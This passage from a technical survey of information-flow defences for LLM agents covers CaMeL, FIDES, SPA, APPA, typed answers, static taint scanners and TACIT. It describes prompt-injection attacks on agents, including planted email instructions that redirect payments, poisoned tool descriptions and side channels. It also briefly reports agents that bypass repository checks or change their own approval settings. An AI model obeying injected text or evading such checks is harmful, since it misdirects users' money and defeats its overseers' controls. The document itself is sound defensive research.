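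Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, measured how this rule affects task completion on AgentDojo, the benchmark from the opening section. AgentDojo has 97 user tasks in four simulated settings (office work, travel, banking and Slack), and a program checks whether the agent completed each one. With no defence, an agent based on OpenAI's GPT-4o completed 98.8% of the banking tasks and 93.3% of the Slack tasks. With a label on its context and a policy check before each tool call, the agent completed 37.5% of the banking tasks and 20.0% of the Slack tasks.

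The main way to avoid this loss is to keep untrusted text away from the planning model, the one that chooses the actions.

### A planning model that never reads the email

In *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, Willison (2023) proposed using two models. A *privileged* model takes the user's request and can call tools. A *quarantined* model reads untrusted text and has no tools. An ordinary program, the controller, passes messages between them.

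Suppose the user asks the payment agent to pay the landlord the rent stated in today's email, and an attacker has added an instruction to that email to pay the power company instead. The agent would work like this:

1. The privileged model asks for the email. The controller fetches it, stores the text as `$VAR1` and tells the model only that name.
2. The privileged model asks how much rent `$VAR1` mentions. The controller sends the email to the quarantined model and stores the answer, 200, as `$VAR2`.
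3. The privileged model requests a payment of `$VAR2` to the landlord. The controller fills in the number and calls the payment tool.

Only the quarantined model reads the attacker's instruction, and it cannot call a tool. Willison allowed one exception to this separation. If the quarantined model sorts text into fixed categories, the controller may pass its answer to the privileged model after checking that the answer is one of those categories.

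Willison called the proposal "pretty bad". It makes assistants harder to build, and one programming mistake could let untrusted text reach the privileged model. An attacker could also trick the user into pasting that text into a request.

Researchers at Google DeepMind later found another weakness, described in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025). In their example, a user wants to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in some meeting notes. An instruction planted in the notes can make the quarantined model return the attacker's address instead. The payment agent has the same problem if the user says only "pay the bill in my inbox". The quarantined model must then supply the payee, and the controller will fill in "power company" without checking where the name came from. The pattern stops untrusted text from choosing the tool,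 but it does not provide argument integrity.

### CaMeL's record of sources

The DeepMind team's system, CaMeL, also checks the arguments. As Willison explains, its privileged model turns the user's request into a program in a restricted form of Python. A special interpreter runs the program and records which other values each value came from. Before each tool call, the interpreter compares this record with the tool's policy. The records are labels that list a value's sources and permitted readers. The team calls them capabilities, but they are not the unforgeable references that object-capability languages call by that name.

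For "pay the bill in my inbox", the program might be:

```
email  = get_latest_email()
payee  = ask_quarantined("Who sent this bill?", email)
amount = ask_quarantined("How much is due?", email)
pay(payee, amount)
```

Both `payee` and `amount` come from `email`. If the policy for `pay` requires a payee from a trusted source, the interpreter stops at the last line or asks the user for approval, whatever name the quarantined model returned.

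If the user had named the landlord, the last line would be `pay("landlord", amount)`. The policy would accept the payee, and `authorize` would then allow the request because 300 + 200 does not exceed 500. The email could still change the amount, though `authorize` would refuse anything above 200. A stricter policy could also require a trusted amount, but the agent would then need the user's approval for every sum it took from an email.

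CaMeL enforces argument integrity at run time, so a violation may appear only when the program reaches the tool call. It assumes policy integrity, meaning that the model cannot modify the interpreter or the policies. The DeepMind team acknowledged that someone has to write and maintain the policies, and that approval requests can tire users.

According to Narisetty and colleagues, CaMeL solved 77% of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and no attack within its threat model succeeded. It used about 2.8 times as many input tokens and 2.7 times as many output tokens.

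The team also demonstrated two side channels against its own system. One used an indirect dependency, which can arise through an implicit flow like this one:

```
if ask_quarantined("Is the rent overdue?", email):
    pay("landlord", 200)
```

The payee and the amount come from the user's request, but the email determines whether the agent pays. In the other side channel, an attacker can trigger an error that affects whether later steps run.

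### FIDES and the label on the context

Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) point out in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* that the plan in CaMeL cannot depend on what the tools return. FIDES, which Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, lets the planning model choose one step at a time and look at results if necessary.

FIDES keeps a label for the planning model's context. When a tool returns data, FIDES compares each field's label with the context's label. If adding the field would not raise the context's label, FIDES adds it to the context. Otherwise, FIDES stores the field in a variable and includes only the variable's name. The table traces the request to pay the landlord the rent in today's email.

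| Tool call by the planning model | Result | Context label afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| `read_emails(1)` | FIDES stores the body, labelled U, as `#email` | T |
| `query_llm("How much is the rent?", #email)` | FIDES stores the quarantined model's answer, labelled U, as `#rent` | T |
| `pay("landlord", #rent)` | The decision to call and the payee have the label T, and the amount has the label U | T |

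Suppose the policy for `pay` requires the label T on the decision to call it and on the payee, but accepts an untrusted amount. FIDES then passes the request to `authorize`, which allows it.

The planning model can also open `#email` and read it, which gives its context the label U. The attacker's instruction might then cause the model to request a payment to the power company, but the policy would block that request because it came from an untrusted context. It would also block a legitimate request to pay the landlord for the same reason.

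Some tasks depend on what a message says, like the opening section's example of adding a meeting to the calendar if an email requests one. For these tasks, FIDES can restrict the quarantined model's answer to a type such as a Boolean (true or false) or an enumeration (one of a fixed list of values). It records the type in the label, so a policy can accept an untrusted Boolean but reject untrusted text. Such a policy endorses data, in the previous section's sense, because of its type.

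FIDES aims for argument integrity, and its policies can also require that the decision to make the call be trusted. It enforces both at run time. Costa and colleagues proved that, if the model is deterministic, FIDES's planning loop enforces explicit secrecy, the property of taint trackers described in the earlier section on missed flows. The proof does not cover information carried by the order of the tool calls. Costa and colleagues considered noninterference too restrictive. Applied to trust, it would essentially prevent the agent from making a payment after opening any email.

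Neither CaMeL nor FIDES establishes request-only influence for a whole agent. Both check tool calls, so neither would catch the faulty daily reset.

With policy checks on, FIDES completed 52.5% of the banking tasks and 47.6% of the Slack tasks, considerably more than the simpler labelled agent. Many of the failures were intended. For example, several banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the policy forbids. FIDES completed fewer travel tasks than the simpler agent (41% compared with 73%), partly because GPT-4o often used the variables incorrectly. Across the four settings, FIDES's average completion rate was 8 percentage points higher than the simpler agent's, and 16 points higher when both used OpenAI's reasoning model o1.

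In the attack tests, 152 injections succeeded against the undefended agent, 21 against FIDES with its policy checks off, and none against FIDES with the checks on. The tests did not use typed answers, so they do not show how safe it is to endorse data by type.

### What a Boolean can still carry

Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025) made typed answers the main defence in *Better Privilege Separation for Agents by Restricting Data Types*. Their quarantined agent may send the privileged agent only integers, decimal numbers, Booleans and choices from a fixed list. They argue that these types cannot contain an instruction and so cannot carry a prompt injection.

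They tested the idea on three agents:

- A shopping agent reads product reviews. The quarantined model turns each review into two numbers, for how strongly it supports the product and how relevant it is, and the privileged model sees the medians.
- A calendar agent arranges meetings by email. The quarantined model extracts the proposed times from a fixed set of slots, so the model that can read the user's calendar never reads the emails.
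- A coding agent fixes reported bugs. The quarantined model reads the report and returns the number of a file and a list of line numbers.

No attack succeeded against any of the three, and the first two remained as useful as their undefended versions. The tests were fairly narrow. In the coding experiment, for example, the attack was a single prewritten instruction to create an unrelated file.

A restricted type limits how much an attacker can communicate, but it does not guarantee that the answer is true. A choice among n options carries at most log₂ n bits, so a Boolean carries at most one bit and a choice among the payment agent's three payees at most about 1.6. Ten Boolean answers can together select among 2¹⁰ = 1,024 courses of action.

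If the quarantined model has to choose a payee from the list, the attacker's email can make it choose the power company. The money then goes to the wrong payee, even though the privileged model never reads an instruction. Jacob and colleagues recognize a similar limit in the shopping agent, whose medians are reliable only if attackers control less than half of the reviews. The coding agent's list of line numbers looks restricted, but a long enough list of integers can encode any text. To exploit this, an attacker would need the privileged model to decode the message and obey it.

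Typed answers therefore protect the planning model better than they protect the arguments.

### Measuring influence

Štorek and colleagues try to replace the worst-case label with a measurement. Their method, GIF, takes part of the prompt, such as one sentence of an email, and estimates how strongly small random changes to the numbers that represent it inside the model would affect the probabilities of the next token.

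The quantity it estimates is the mutual information I(X; Y), the number of bits that the output Y reveals about the change X. An exact calculation is impractical for a large model, so GIF approximates the model's behaviour near the given prompt by a linear channel with random noise N:

Y = AX + N

I(X; Y) = ½ log₂ det(E + τAAᵀ)

Here A comes from the model's derivatives at that prompt, τ is the variance of the changes, and E is the identity matrix. When A is large, small changes to the input cause large changes in the output, so the score is high.

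In one example, an employer tells an agent to recommend only candidates with five years of relevant experience. An unqualified applicant's CV contains an instruction to recommend the applicant at a salary of $200,000, and the agent complies. GIF attributes 82 bits of influence to the instruction, 27 to the employer's criteria and 16 to the rest of the text. A harness could use these scores to identify the untrusted sentence behind the recommendation, instead of labelling every later output untrusted.

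Štorek and colleagues used the proof language Lean to verify that GIF does not underestimate the true flow. The theorem holds only for small changes around one prompt and under assumptions about how smoothly the model behaves. It does not bound the effect of an attacker replacing a whole sentence. The harness also needs a cutoff score below which it ignores influence, even though one bit can decide a payment. GIF found nearly all the harmful flows in tests on three benchmarks, so it is useful for deciding what to examine more closely, but it does not guarantee isolation.

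### Labels that last between requests

Agents increasingly keep information from one request to the next. Girrens and Wang (2026), in *SPA*, describe a user who asks an agent on Monday to find an invoice from Acme and remember the details. The invoice contains an attacker's account number. On Tuesday the user says "pay the invoice we discussed yesterday". If the harness stored the account number without its label, the agent could treat it as trusted because it came from its own memory.

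SPA stores every result with its label. When the user makes a later request, the planning model sees only a description of each stored result, such as its type and what it represents. The harness retrieves the value and its label only while carrying out the plan.

In SPA, the planning model writes a complete plan for each request before any tool runs, using a small language with six kinds of step. A checker then analyzes the plan using a program-counter label, as in the type systems of the 1990s, so SPA would reject the overdue-rent program shown earlier if the policy for `pay` required trusted input. SPA aims to protect argument integrity with this static check, which it must repeat for every new plan. If the checker rejects a plan, SPA ends the request without returning the reason to the model, so an attacker cannot use the checker's output to refine a bad plan.

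Attackers succeeded in none of the AgentDojo tests and in 0.2% of tests on a version with several requests in sequence. But the label checks reduced the share of tasks completed from 53.0% to 29.0% on the original benchmark and from 62.5% to 35.3% on the longer version. Girrens and Wang attribute most of the loss to legitimate tasks, such as paying an invoice, that pass untrusted values to important tools. Checking a plan in advance catches implicit flows that CaMeL and FIDES can miss, but it does not make the untrusted values trustworthy.

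### After a refusal

In *APPA*, Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues (2026) studied what an agent can do after label creep causes a policy to block it. They proved that further reading can never unblock a payment that requires a trusted context.

When APPA blocks a call, it looks for remedies the deployer has registered. A person or a fixed rule may approve the exact call, or a trusted program may clean the data. An approval applies to one call and leaves the context's label unchanged, so approving this month's rent would not let the next payment through.

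The agent can also avoid the problem by reading the email in a *child branch*, a temporary copy of the conversation. The branch takes on the untrusted label and may return only a value of a permitted form, while the main conversation stays trusted. Kravchenko and colleagues note that a malicious branch can still return a false value of that form, so a deployer who treats its answer as trusted adds that decision to the trusted base.

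Some tools read and send data in a single call. One test tool, for example, reads a confidential ledger and emails it to an outside address. A monitor that checked only the label in force before the call would allow the call, because the agent has not yet read anything confidential. APPA works out the label that the call would produce and checks it before the tool runs.

APPA works at run time and mainly protects argument integrity, but also approvals. Kravchenko and colleagues proved that a model cannot forge an approval or extend what an approver is allowed to permit, if the trusted base works correctly. Across their benchmarks, the agent completed 64.2% to 91% of tasks, and no attack succeeded in 1,320 protected runs.

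Kolluri and colleagues instead let the user endorse data. If an email lists ten jobs that each require a consequential tool call, the user can endorse the email once instead of approving ten calls. Their agent, Prudentia, builds on FIDES and tells the planning model about labels and policies so that it can avoid unnecessary refusals. On AgentDojo, it completed up to 9% more tasks than FIDES without human help and reduced the number of interventions by a factor of up to 1.9. The risk is that a user who endorses an email also endorses any malicious instruction they missed in it.

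Kolluri and colleagues also argue that the usual comparisons overstate how much label-based defences reduce an agent's usefulness. In benchmarks, the undefended agent can act freely, whereas many real products ask a person to approve consequential actions. An agent with a label system may complete fewer tasks on its own than an unrestricted agent, but still need fewer approvals than a product that asks before every such action.

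### Labels in Microsoft's products

Microsoft has added experimental label tracking to the command-line version of GitHub Copilot. It is off by default and does not yet cover all tools. GitHub's tool server can label content from public repositories as untrusted and public, and content from private repositories as trusted and private. The "trusted" label is wrong if someone has copied a stranger's text into a private repository.

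Microsoft also includes FIDES as an experimental feature in Agent Framework, its software for building agents. The release announcement, *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026), warns that "a tool you forget to label is treated as trusted/public". If a programmer forgot to label the payment agent's email tool, the context would therefore keep the label T after the agent read the attacker's email. The policy check would run correctly and allow the payment to the power company.

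Microsoft's product documentation describes a safer default, which treats the output of an unlabelled tool as untrusted. But according to the same documentation, an individual content item without a label counts as trusted and public. Developers who rely on these defaults therefore need to test which one applies to each tool's output.

Narisetty and colleagues consider label assignment the trusted base of the whole approach and found it under-specified in every system they surveyed.

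### Why a benchmark score is not a proof

In the AgentDojo tests of FIDES, Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if at least one of the benchmark's attacks used it. The absence of successful attacks is therefore good evidence that the checks work when the labels cover every route an attacker uses, but not that a developer who doesn't know the attacks in advance would label the right fields.

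Automatic scoring can also be wrong. AgentDojo's program counted three attacks against FIDES as successful, but Costa and colleagues rejected them after inspecting them by hand. In a banking task, the user asked the agent to change a password if any recent transaction looked suspicious. FIDES had hidden the transaction descriptions, so the agent guessed from a large amount that a transaction was suspicious and changed the password. AgentDojo scored the task as passed.

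If no attack succeeds in 1,320 independent trials, the true success rate could still be as high as about 0.2%, at the 95% confidence level. This bound holds only if future attacks resemble the tested ones, but an attacker can study the defence and look for an attack it doesn't stop.

Narisetty and colleagues therefore tested Progent, which checks each tool call against rules, with an attack designed for it. A language model writes and updates Progent's rules, so they disguised the harmful action as a routine step the user had already authorized, hoping that this model would permit it. The table compares the results with the undefended rates from the opening section.

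| Setting | No defence | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Office work | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |

Progent cut successful attacks to about a sixth, and the adaptive attack did no better on average than the standard one. The defence also reduced the share of tasks completed under the standard attack from 45.2% to 27.1% and needed about 15 times as many model calls per task.

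The experiment was small, using only the small model from the opening section and eight user tasks from each of the three settings, repeated three times. The adaptive attack may also have been weak, because its gentler wording probably made the agent less likely to obey. Narisetty and colleagues did not use the model's weights to optimize the injected text. They also did not try an attack that needs only tool calls the rules already allow, such as an email that gets the payment agent to send the rent to the power company.

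## Static scans of existing agent code, 2024 to 2026

Run-time labels protect only agents designed to use them. Most agents are ordinary Python or TypeScript programs, whose types don't distinguish trusted data from untrusted data. The static method available for these programs is to scan the source code for paths from model output to sensitive operations. Such scans have found many real flaws, but a clean scan does not prove that no such path exists.

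Published flaws suggest what to search for. Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild*, studied 295 GitHub security advisories from January 2025 to January 2026 that mention components for language models. Code injection, in which a program runs an attacker's text as code, was the most common weakness, with 24 occurrences. Command injection and unsafe deserialization (rebuilding objects from untrusted data) followed with 22 each. Shifat and colleagues found no new kind of coding error specific to language models. The counts are only a rough guide, because they selected advisories by keyword and 35 of the advisories concern software unrelated to language models.

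Agents' tools have similar flaws. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (Shi, Fu and colleagues, 2026) examined 53 vulnerabilities in 45 servers that offer tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard interface between agents and tools. In 81% of the vulnerabilities, untrusted input reached a sensitive operation.

### Sources, sinks and sanitizers

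A scan starts from three lists. *Sources* are the places where untrusted data enters, such as a model's reply. *Sinks* are operations that this data must not reach. *Sanitizers* are functions that make a value safe, so the scan stops following the value there. The scan also builds a *call graph*, a map of which functions can call which others, and uses it to follow values between functions.

Here is the payment agent's faulty summary, with the number extracted in a separate function:

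```
function read_total(s):
    return find_number(s)

summary = ask_model("Summarize today's payments")
set_total(read_total(summary))
```

Here the source is the result of `ask_model`, and the sink is the argument of `set_total`, which overwrites the day's total. The scan marks `summary` as untrusted and follows it through `read_total` and `find_number`. When the returned value reaches `set_total`, the scan reports the path.

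A static scan can miss a flaw if it treats an inadequate check as a sanitizer. Shi and colleagues describe an MCP tool that converted web pages to text and could be tricked into fetching pages from the server's private network. A contributor added a check that rejected private addresses, but a user pointed out that attackers could still bypass it, so a scan that counted the check as a sanitizer would have missed the flaw.

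### Calls that pass through the model

An ordinary call graph has a gap where the model chooses a tool:

```
@tool
function pay_bill(payee, amount):
    submit(Request(payee, amount))

agent = Agent(model, tools = [pay_bill], memory = notes)
```

No line of this program calls `pay_bill`. The `@tool` mark registers the function with an agent framework, ready-made code that calls whichever tool the model's reply names. *ACaM* (Santra, Kirat and colleagues, 2026) points out that general scanners such as Pysa, CodeQL and Semgrep do not represent this boundary between the model's reply and the tool. It argues that replacing the model with a dummy function that passes taint from input to output is not enough, because this breaks legitimate flows and misses real problems.

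*AGENTFLOW* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) fills the gap with a dependency graph. Its nodes are agents, prompts, models, tools, memory and control policies such as approval steps. Its edges record which parts belong together, which agent can call which tool, and where data can flow. AgentFlow draws the edges by recognizing 143 constructs from five frameworks. For the program above, it would connect the agent to `pay_bill` and, in both directions, to `notes`. If a second agent also read `notes`, the graph would show that the first could influence the second.

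AgentFlow then searches for combinations of a prompt p, an agent a and a sensitive tool c that meet three conditions:

- Data from p can reach a.
- a can trigger c, directly or through another agent.
- Text from a can enter c's arguments.

Earlier tools, including LLMSmith (2024) and AgentFuzz (2025), tested applications with generated inputs. Their static parts often relied on general scanners.

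### What three scanners found

Two later projects add evidence about each path. *Beyond Predefined Sinks* (Cui, 2026) describes AgentSecGraph, which starts at each sensitive operation, traces its inputs backwards and records any visible safeguard. *AGENTLENS* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes AgentLens, which finds paths in a graph of the agent, then runs the agent with test inputs to see whether each path leads to a security violation.

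| | AgentFlow | AgentSecGraph | AgentLens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programs scanned | 5,399 | 67 | 5 |
| Results | 4,357 findings in 238 programs | 23,866 sensitive operations, 9,821 with a traced input | 70 paths |
| Flaws confirmed | 73 in a sample of 100 reports | 1 among 22 reproduced behaviours, with 1 more pending | 44 |
| Flaws missed | 9 in a sample of 100 agents without reports | Not measured | 5 of 20 known flaws in another agent, OpenClaw |

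Two of AgentFlow's developers judged its reports by reading the source code. Of the 27 false alarms, 25 were real data paths to harmless operations, such as read-only database queries. Defining sinks more precisely would remove many of these. Missed flaws are a bigger problem for anyone seeking a guarantee. In a sample of 100 agents that had powerful tools but no reports against them, 9 had a flaw. The causes of these misses included tools attached at runtime and custom wrappers around commands.

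Cui shows why a path from a tool to a system command is not in itself a flaw. Three tools might run the same command, one with the agent's input, one after replacing that input with a constant, and one after checking it against a list of permitted values. Of the 22 behaviours Cui reproduced, 20 had protections or limits on their use and did not count as vulnerabilities. The study gives no precision or recall. AgentSecGraph traced inputs for 84% of file writes but under 2% of browser operations, and Cui warns against interpreting such differences as differences in safety.

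Test runs remove most false alarms but, like penetration tests, cannot rule out further flaws. On Langflow, a program for building agents, AgentLens found 11 confirmed flaws, AgentFuzz found 3 and Agent Audit, a purely static tool, found none. Twelve of AgentLens's 44 findings now have numbers in the public CVE catalogue. One of them let the coding agent Roo-Code apply patches to files outside its workspace. A payment agent with that flaw could change its policy file even if the harness kept the file outside the project directory.

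### A rule that fails the build

These scanners search mainly for dangerous operations such as running commands, and a general list of sinks does not include a household's payment limit. GitHub has added agent queries to its scanner CodeQL, but the one announced in GitHub's *CodeQL 2.26.0 adds Kotlin 2.4.0 support and AI prompt injection detection* (2026) tracks data into the model rather than out of it. It detects user input that flows into the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions. GitHub's *CodeQL documentation* also lists flow models for the Python modules `openai` and `agents`, which could help a custom rule recognize model calls, but developers still have to define the policy and state as sinks themselves.

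The payment agent needs some preparation first. The harness should change its policy and state only through a few functions in one module, so that the rule has a short list of sinks. In a general notation, the rules could be:

```
rule policy:
    sources:     results of ask_model and run_model_program
    sinks:       arguments of set_payees and set_limit
    sanitizers:  none

rule state:
    sources:     results of ask_model and run_model_program
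    sinks:       argument of set_total
    sanitizers:  submit

rule access:
    only submit may call pay
    only submit and start_day may call set_total
    only the store module may assign PAYEES, LIMIT or spent
    no code may replace authorize

if any rule is broken, fail the build
```

The `state` rule needs an exception because approved payments change the total by amounts that come from the model, so every build would fail without one. The scan therefore stops following values when they enter `submit`, and a person has to check that `submit` adds only approved amounts.

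The `policy` rule has no exception, so it tracks the request into `submit` and would flag a line there such as `set_limit(r.amount)`. Together, the two rules approximate the three labels from the section on type systems, where requests may affect the total but not the limit.

The `access` rule catches some flaws that involve no copied value. The `state` rule misses the faulty daily reset because it is an implicit flow that ends in `set_total(0)`. The `access` rule catches it because that call is outside `submit` and `start_day`. A programmer could still call `start_day` from the same faulty branch, so someone must also review the callers of `start_day`. The `access` rule also catches code that calls `pay` without going through `submit`.

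False alarms should be rarer here than in a general scan. Many agents have good reasons to send model output to a file or a web service, but there is no good reason for the payment agent to send it to `set_limit`.

The rules and the build settings are part of the trusted base. A coding agent that can edit them can disable the scan, much as Copilot could once change its own approval settings. Lv and colleagues found that the coding agent Aider could bypass the checks a repository runs before accepting a change. The scan should therefore run on a build server that the agent cannot configure.

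### What a clean result can miss

Each of these lines can change the payment agent's policy or total in a way that a scan may not follow:

```
handlers[name](value)              # dynamic dispatch
setattr(policy, field, value)      # reflection
client.on_reply(update_total)      # callback
write_file("day.txt", summary)     # data the harness reads back later
```

In dynamic dispatch, the program chooses a function at runtime. If `name` is "limit", the first line might call `set_limit`, but those words never appear together in the source. Reflection lets a program refer to its own parts by name, so the second line can change any field of the policy. In the third line, the harness gives `update_total` to a library, which calls it when a reply arrives. A scan cannot detect that call without a description of the library. The last line splits the path if the harness writes the model's summary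 to a file and another function reads the total from it the next morning.

ACaM follows data through shared variables, files and databases by making each one a node in its graph. In an example from Santra and colleagues, a news tool stores its access token in a shared dictionary, and another tool sends the whole dictionary to a preferences service. The two tools together leak the token, though each looks harmless alone. Santra and colleagues planted leaks in copies of ten real agents and scored how fully each method reconstructed them. ACaM averaged 0.98 out of 1, and the methods that used only static analysis scored at most 0.34. These tests covered only leaked secrets, so they don't show how well ACaM would find changes to a policy.

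When ACaM cannot resolve a piece of code, it marks the code UNKNOWN instead of safe. A build rule could be similarly cautious and fail the build whenever the scan finds an unresolved call in code that can reach the policy. Programmers would then have to replace lines like `setattr(policy, field, value)` with ordinary assignments that the scan can check.

A scan can also miss violations because its lists of sources and sinks are incomplete. If a programmer adds a module that contacts the model through a web request instead of `ask_model`, the scan treats the replies as trusted. If developers later add a separate weekend limit to the harness, they may forget to list it as a sink. They can catch some of these failures by keeping a test copy of the harness with deliberate violations and confirming that the scan still reports them, though this covers only the violations they thought to include.

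A scan at build time also cannot examine programs that the model will write later.

### Finding flaws and proving their absence

A tool that looks for flaws can ignore a call it cannot resolve and miss only one report, but an analysis that proves there are no flaws must include every flow that could occur, even if this produces false alarms. AgentFlow partly does this by assuming that an agent may call any tool attached to it, but it still missed flows through constructs it did not recognize.

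In *Soundness Checking of Taint Flow Models*, Kishor, Nicolet and Dodds (2026) show what a proof requires for Go programs. Large programs call so much library code that a precise analysis can take hours. Analysts therefore use summaries, which list the inputs that can affect each of a function's outputs. If a summary leaves out a real flow, every result that depends on that summary may be wrong.

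Their method has a language model guess the summary and a conventional algorithm check it. Suppose a Go version of the payment agent has a function `saveReply(text, log, ledger)` that adds the model's text and the day's total to a log. The guessed summary is

text → log, ledger → log.

The checker lists every other possible flow among the three and tries to prove that it cannot happen:

- Nothing can flow back into `text`, because Go passes a string by value and the function cannot change the caller's copy.
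- Nothing can flow into `ledger` if neither `saveReply` nor any function it calls writes to the ledger's memory.

If these quick checks fail, the algorithm determines which flows the called functions must not contain and checks those functions in turn. A wrong guess may make the check fail, but it cannot make a false summary pass if the method's assumptions hold.

Kishor and colleagues tested 97 summaries from six large Go codebases and proved them correct for 93% of the methods they covered. They also used the summaries to prove nine flow properties on which the ordinary analysis had timed out.

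The proofs assume that the program does not use reflection or unsafe memory operations, and that no two threads access the same data in conflicting ways. Each proof covers one version of one application, so developers must repeat the check after every change. The proofs also do not cover implicit flows such as the faulty daily reset. Python has no fixed types to support the quick check on `text`, and its programs often use reflection and choose functions at run time. A comparable proof for a Python harness would therefore require programmers to avoid those features in any code that can reach the policy or its state.

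## Checking a model's program before it runs, 2025 to 2026

A checker can examine each program that a model writes after the agent has started, which a build-time scan cannot do. In this approach, the model writes a whole plan or program instead of a single tool call, and the harness runs it only if the checker accepts it. If the checker rejects it, the harness can return the error so that the model can try again. If the checker is sound, its guarantee covers every program the model could write, including one dictated by an attacker.

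SPA, one of the label systems described earlier, checks a model's plan before it runs. Its plans can use six kinds of step. Other systems from 2025 and 2026 accept programs with branches and loops, and some accept most of an existing programming language.

### ACE and the plan made without seeing the tools

In *ACE*, Li, Mallick and colleagues consider agents whose tools come from strangers. They attacked IsolateGPT, an earlier system that runs each tool in isolation. In their example, a user asks for a taxi fare, which either of two installed tools, MetroHail and QuickRide, can supply. The attacker controls QuickRide and adds an instruction to its description telling the planning model to leave out MetroHail. The model then omits MetroHail, so the user sees only QuickRide's fare. Isolating the tools does not prevent this, because the attack succeeds before any tool runs.

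ACE's planning model reads only the user's request and, optionally, some trusted background. It invents the tools it needs, giving each a name, a description, and input and output types. It then writes a program in a restricted form of Python that calls these tools. A second step matches each invented tool with an installed one. ACE considers each possible match separately, so QuickRide's description cannot make ACE exclude MetroHail.

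Before running the program, ACE checks its information flows with rules based on Denning's. Each tool has a label that limits what data it may receive. The checker would reject this program if `network_send` has no clearance for financial data:

```
a = ""
for i in range(4):
    network_send(a)
    a = load_bank_details()
```

The first pass through the loop sends an empty text, but the second sends the bank details. ACE finds the leak by analysing the loop body repeatedly until the labels stop changing. It treats a branch's condition as an extra input to everything inside the branch, which has the same effect as a program-counter label.

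ACE never ran an attacker's tool in the 1,054 cases of InjecAgent, a prompt-injection benchmark, because tool outputs never reach the model that chooses the tools. The test did not measure whether an injection could put a wrong value into a legitimate call. ACE used the expected tool in 83.6% of cases with GPT-4o and 60.2% with the open model Qwen-2.5-72B.

Li and colleagues give no formal guarantee that the flow check is sound, because Python's behaviour at run time is too complex. They suggest a purpose-built language as future work. Another option is an existing language whose compiler tracks what code can do.

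### TACIT and capture checking

*Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes TACIT, a system that uses Scala 3, which has an experimental feature called capture checking. TACIT gives the model a tool that accepts Scala code, and runs each snippet only if it compiles. The snippet can reach files, commands and the network only through a library that represents each of them as a capability.

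In an ordinary object-capability language, a reviewer has to follow references to find out what a function can reach. Capture checking records this in the function's type. Suppose `f` is a file. The function `(s: String) => f.write(s)` takes a text, writes it to `f` and returns nothing, so its type is

String ->{f} Unit

The part in braces is the *capture set*, which must include every capability the function uses and may include others. A function of type `String -> Unit` has no capture set and is pure, meaning it can't use any capability, while one of type `String => Unit` may use any. The compiler accepts a pure function where the program allows an effectful one, but not the reverse.

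TACIT uses pure functions to protect secrets. When a snippet reads a protected file, it receives the contents inside a wrapper called `Classified`, and works on them through a method called `map`:

```
class Classified[T]:
  def map[U](op: T -> U): Classified[U]
```

The arrow in `T -> U` means that `map` accepts only pure functions, and its result is wrapped too. The compiler accepts this snippet, which tidies a secret key:

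```
val key = readClassified("/secrets/github.txt")
key.map(k => k.trim.toUpperCase)
```

It rejects this one, a shortened version of code that an agent wrote during the tests:

```
val key = readClassified("/secrets/github.txt")
key.map(k => println(k))
```

Printing requires a capability, which the compiler calls `x$1`. The function therefore has the type `String ->{x$1} Unit`, but `map` requires `String -> Unit`. The compiler reports the mismatch, so the key is never read.

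If the snippet prints the wrapper, the model receives only `Classified(****)`, while the contents appear on the user's screen. A snippet can also send wrapped text to a second, trusted model and receive a wrapped answer, much as in the dual-LLM pattern.

Capture sets also limit how long access lasts. A snippet gets access to a directory by calling `requestFileSystem` with a block of code, and the access ends with the block. If the snippet tries to return a function that would read a file after the block ends, that function's capture set includes the directory's capability. The capability has no meaning outside the block, so the compiler rejects the snippet.

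### Safe mode

Full Scala has features that can make the compiler lose track of a capability. TACIT compiles the model's code in *safe mode*, which imposes six restrictions:

- The code may not use unchecked type casts or pattern matches, which could present an effectful function as a pure one.
- It may not use the language's module of unsafe capture operations.
- It may not use the annotation that switches off certain checks.
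- It may not use reflection at run time.
- It must compile with capture checking on, including tracking of changes to data, and with explicit handling of missing values.
- It may use global objects and functions only if their own implementations are safe.

The last restriction brings back the problem that Joe-E's developers called taming. A library author can mark a module as safe even though it uses forbidden features internally, and the compiler doesn't check the claim.

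Safe mode permits exceptions, because events such as division by zero can occur almost anywhere. TACIT catches them and turns them into ordinary values, which it can wrap like other secrets.

The basic type system behind capture checking has machine-checked soundness proofs. Odersky and colleagues note that a further proof would be needed to show that safe mode provides its stated guarantees.

TACIT's trusted base consists of the Scala compiler, the capability library, the runtime that executes the code and, if present, the trusted local model. The guarantee excludes three things:

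- *External processes.* Once a snippet starts another program, Scala's types no longer apply. TACIT can restrict a snippet to a list of commands, but if the list includes `python`, the snippet can use Python to edit any file the process can reach.
- *Timing.* A pure function can take longer when a secret has a certain value.
- *Termination.* It can also run forever for some values and finish for others.

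### TACIT's tests

The main experiment used a software project containing API keys, a database and confidential documents. Twelve ordinary tasks, each paired with ten prompt injections, made 120 trials. In 11 more trials, the user asked for the secrets directly or pretended to have authority to see them. All 131 trials ran on each of two models, once with the secrets wrapped and once with them as plain text. A trial counted as secure if no secret appeared in the agent's output.

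| Model | Secure trials, wrapped | Secure trials, plain | Tasks completed, wrapped | Tasks completed, plain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 98.5% | 99.2% | 83.3% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 100% | 91.6% | 90.0% | 88.3% |

Most leaks came from users' malicious requests rather than from injections. With plain text, MiniMax revealed secrets in 8 of the 11 malicious requests but only 3 of the 120 injection trials. Sonnet revealed them in 2 of the malicious requests and none of the injection trials. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the wrapper prevents leaks, but it did not test whether an attacker could change a decision or an argument.

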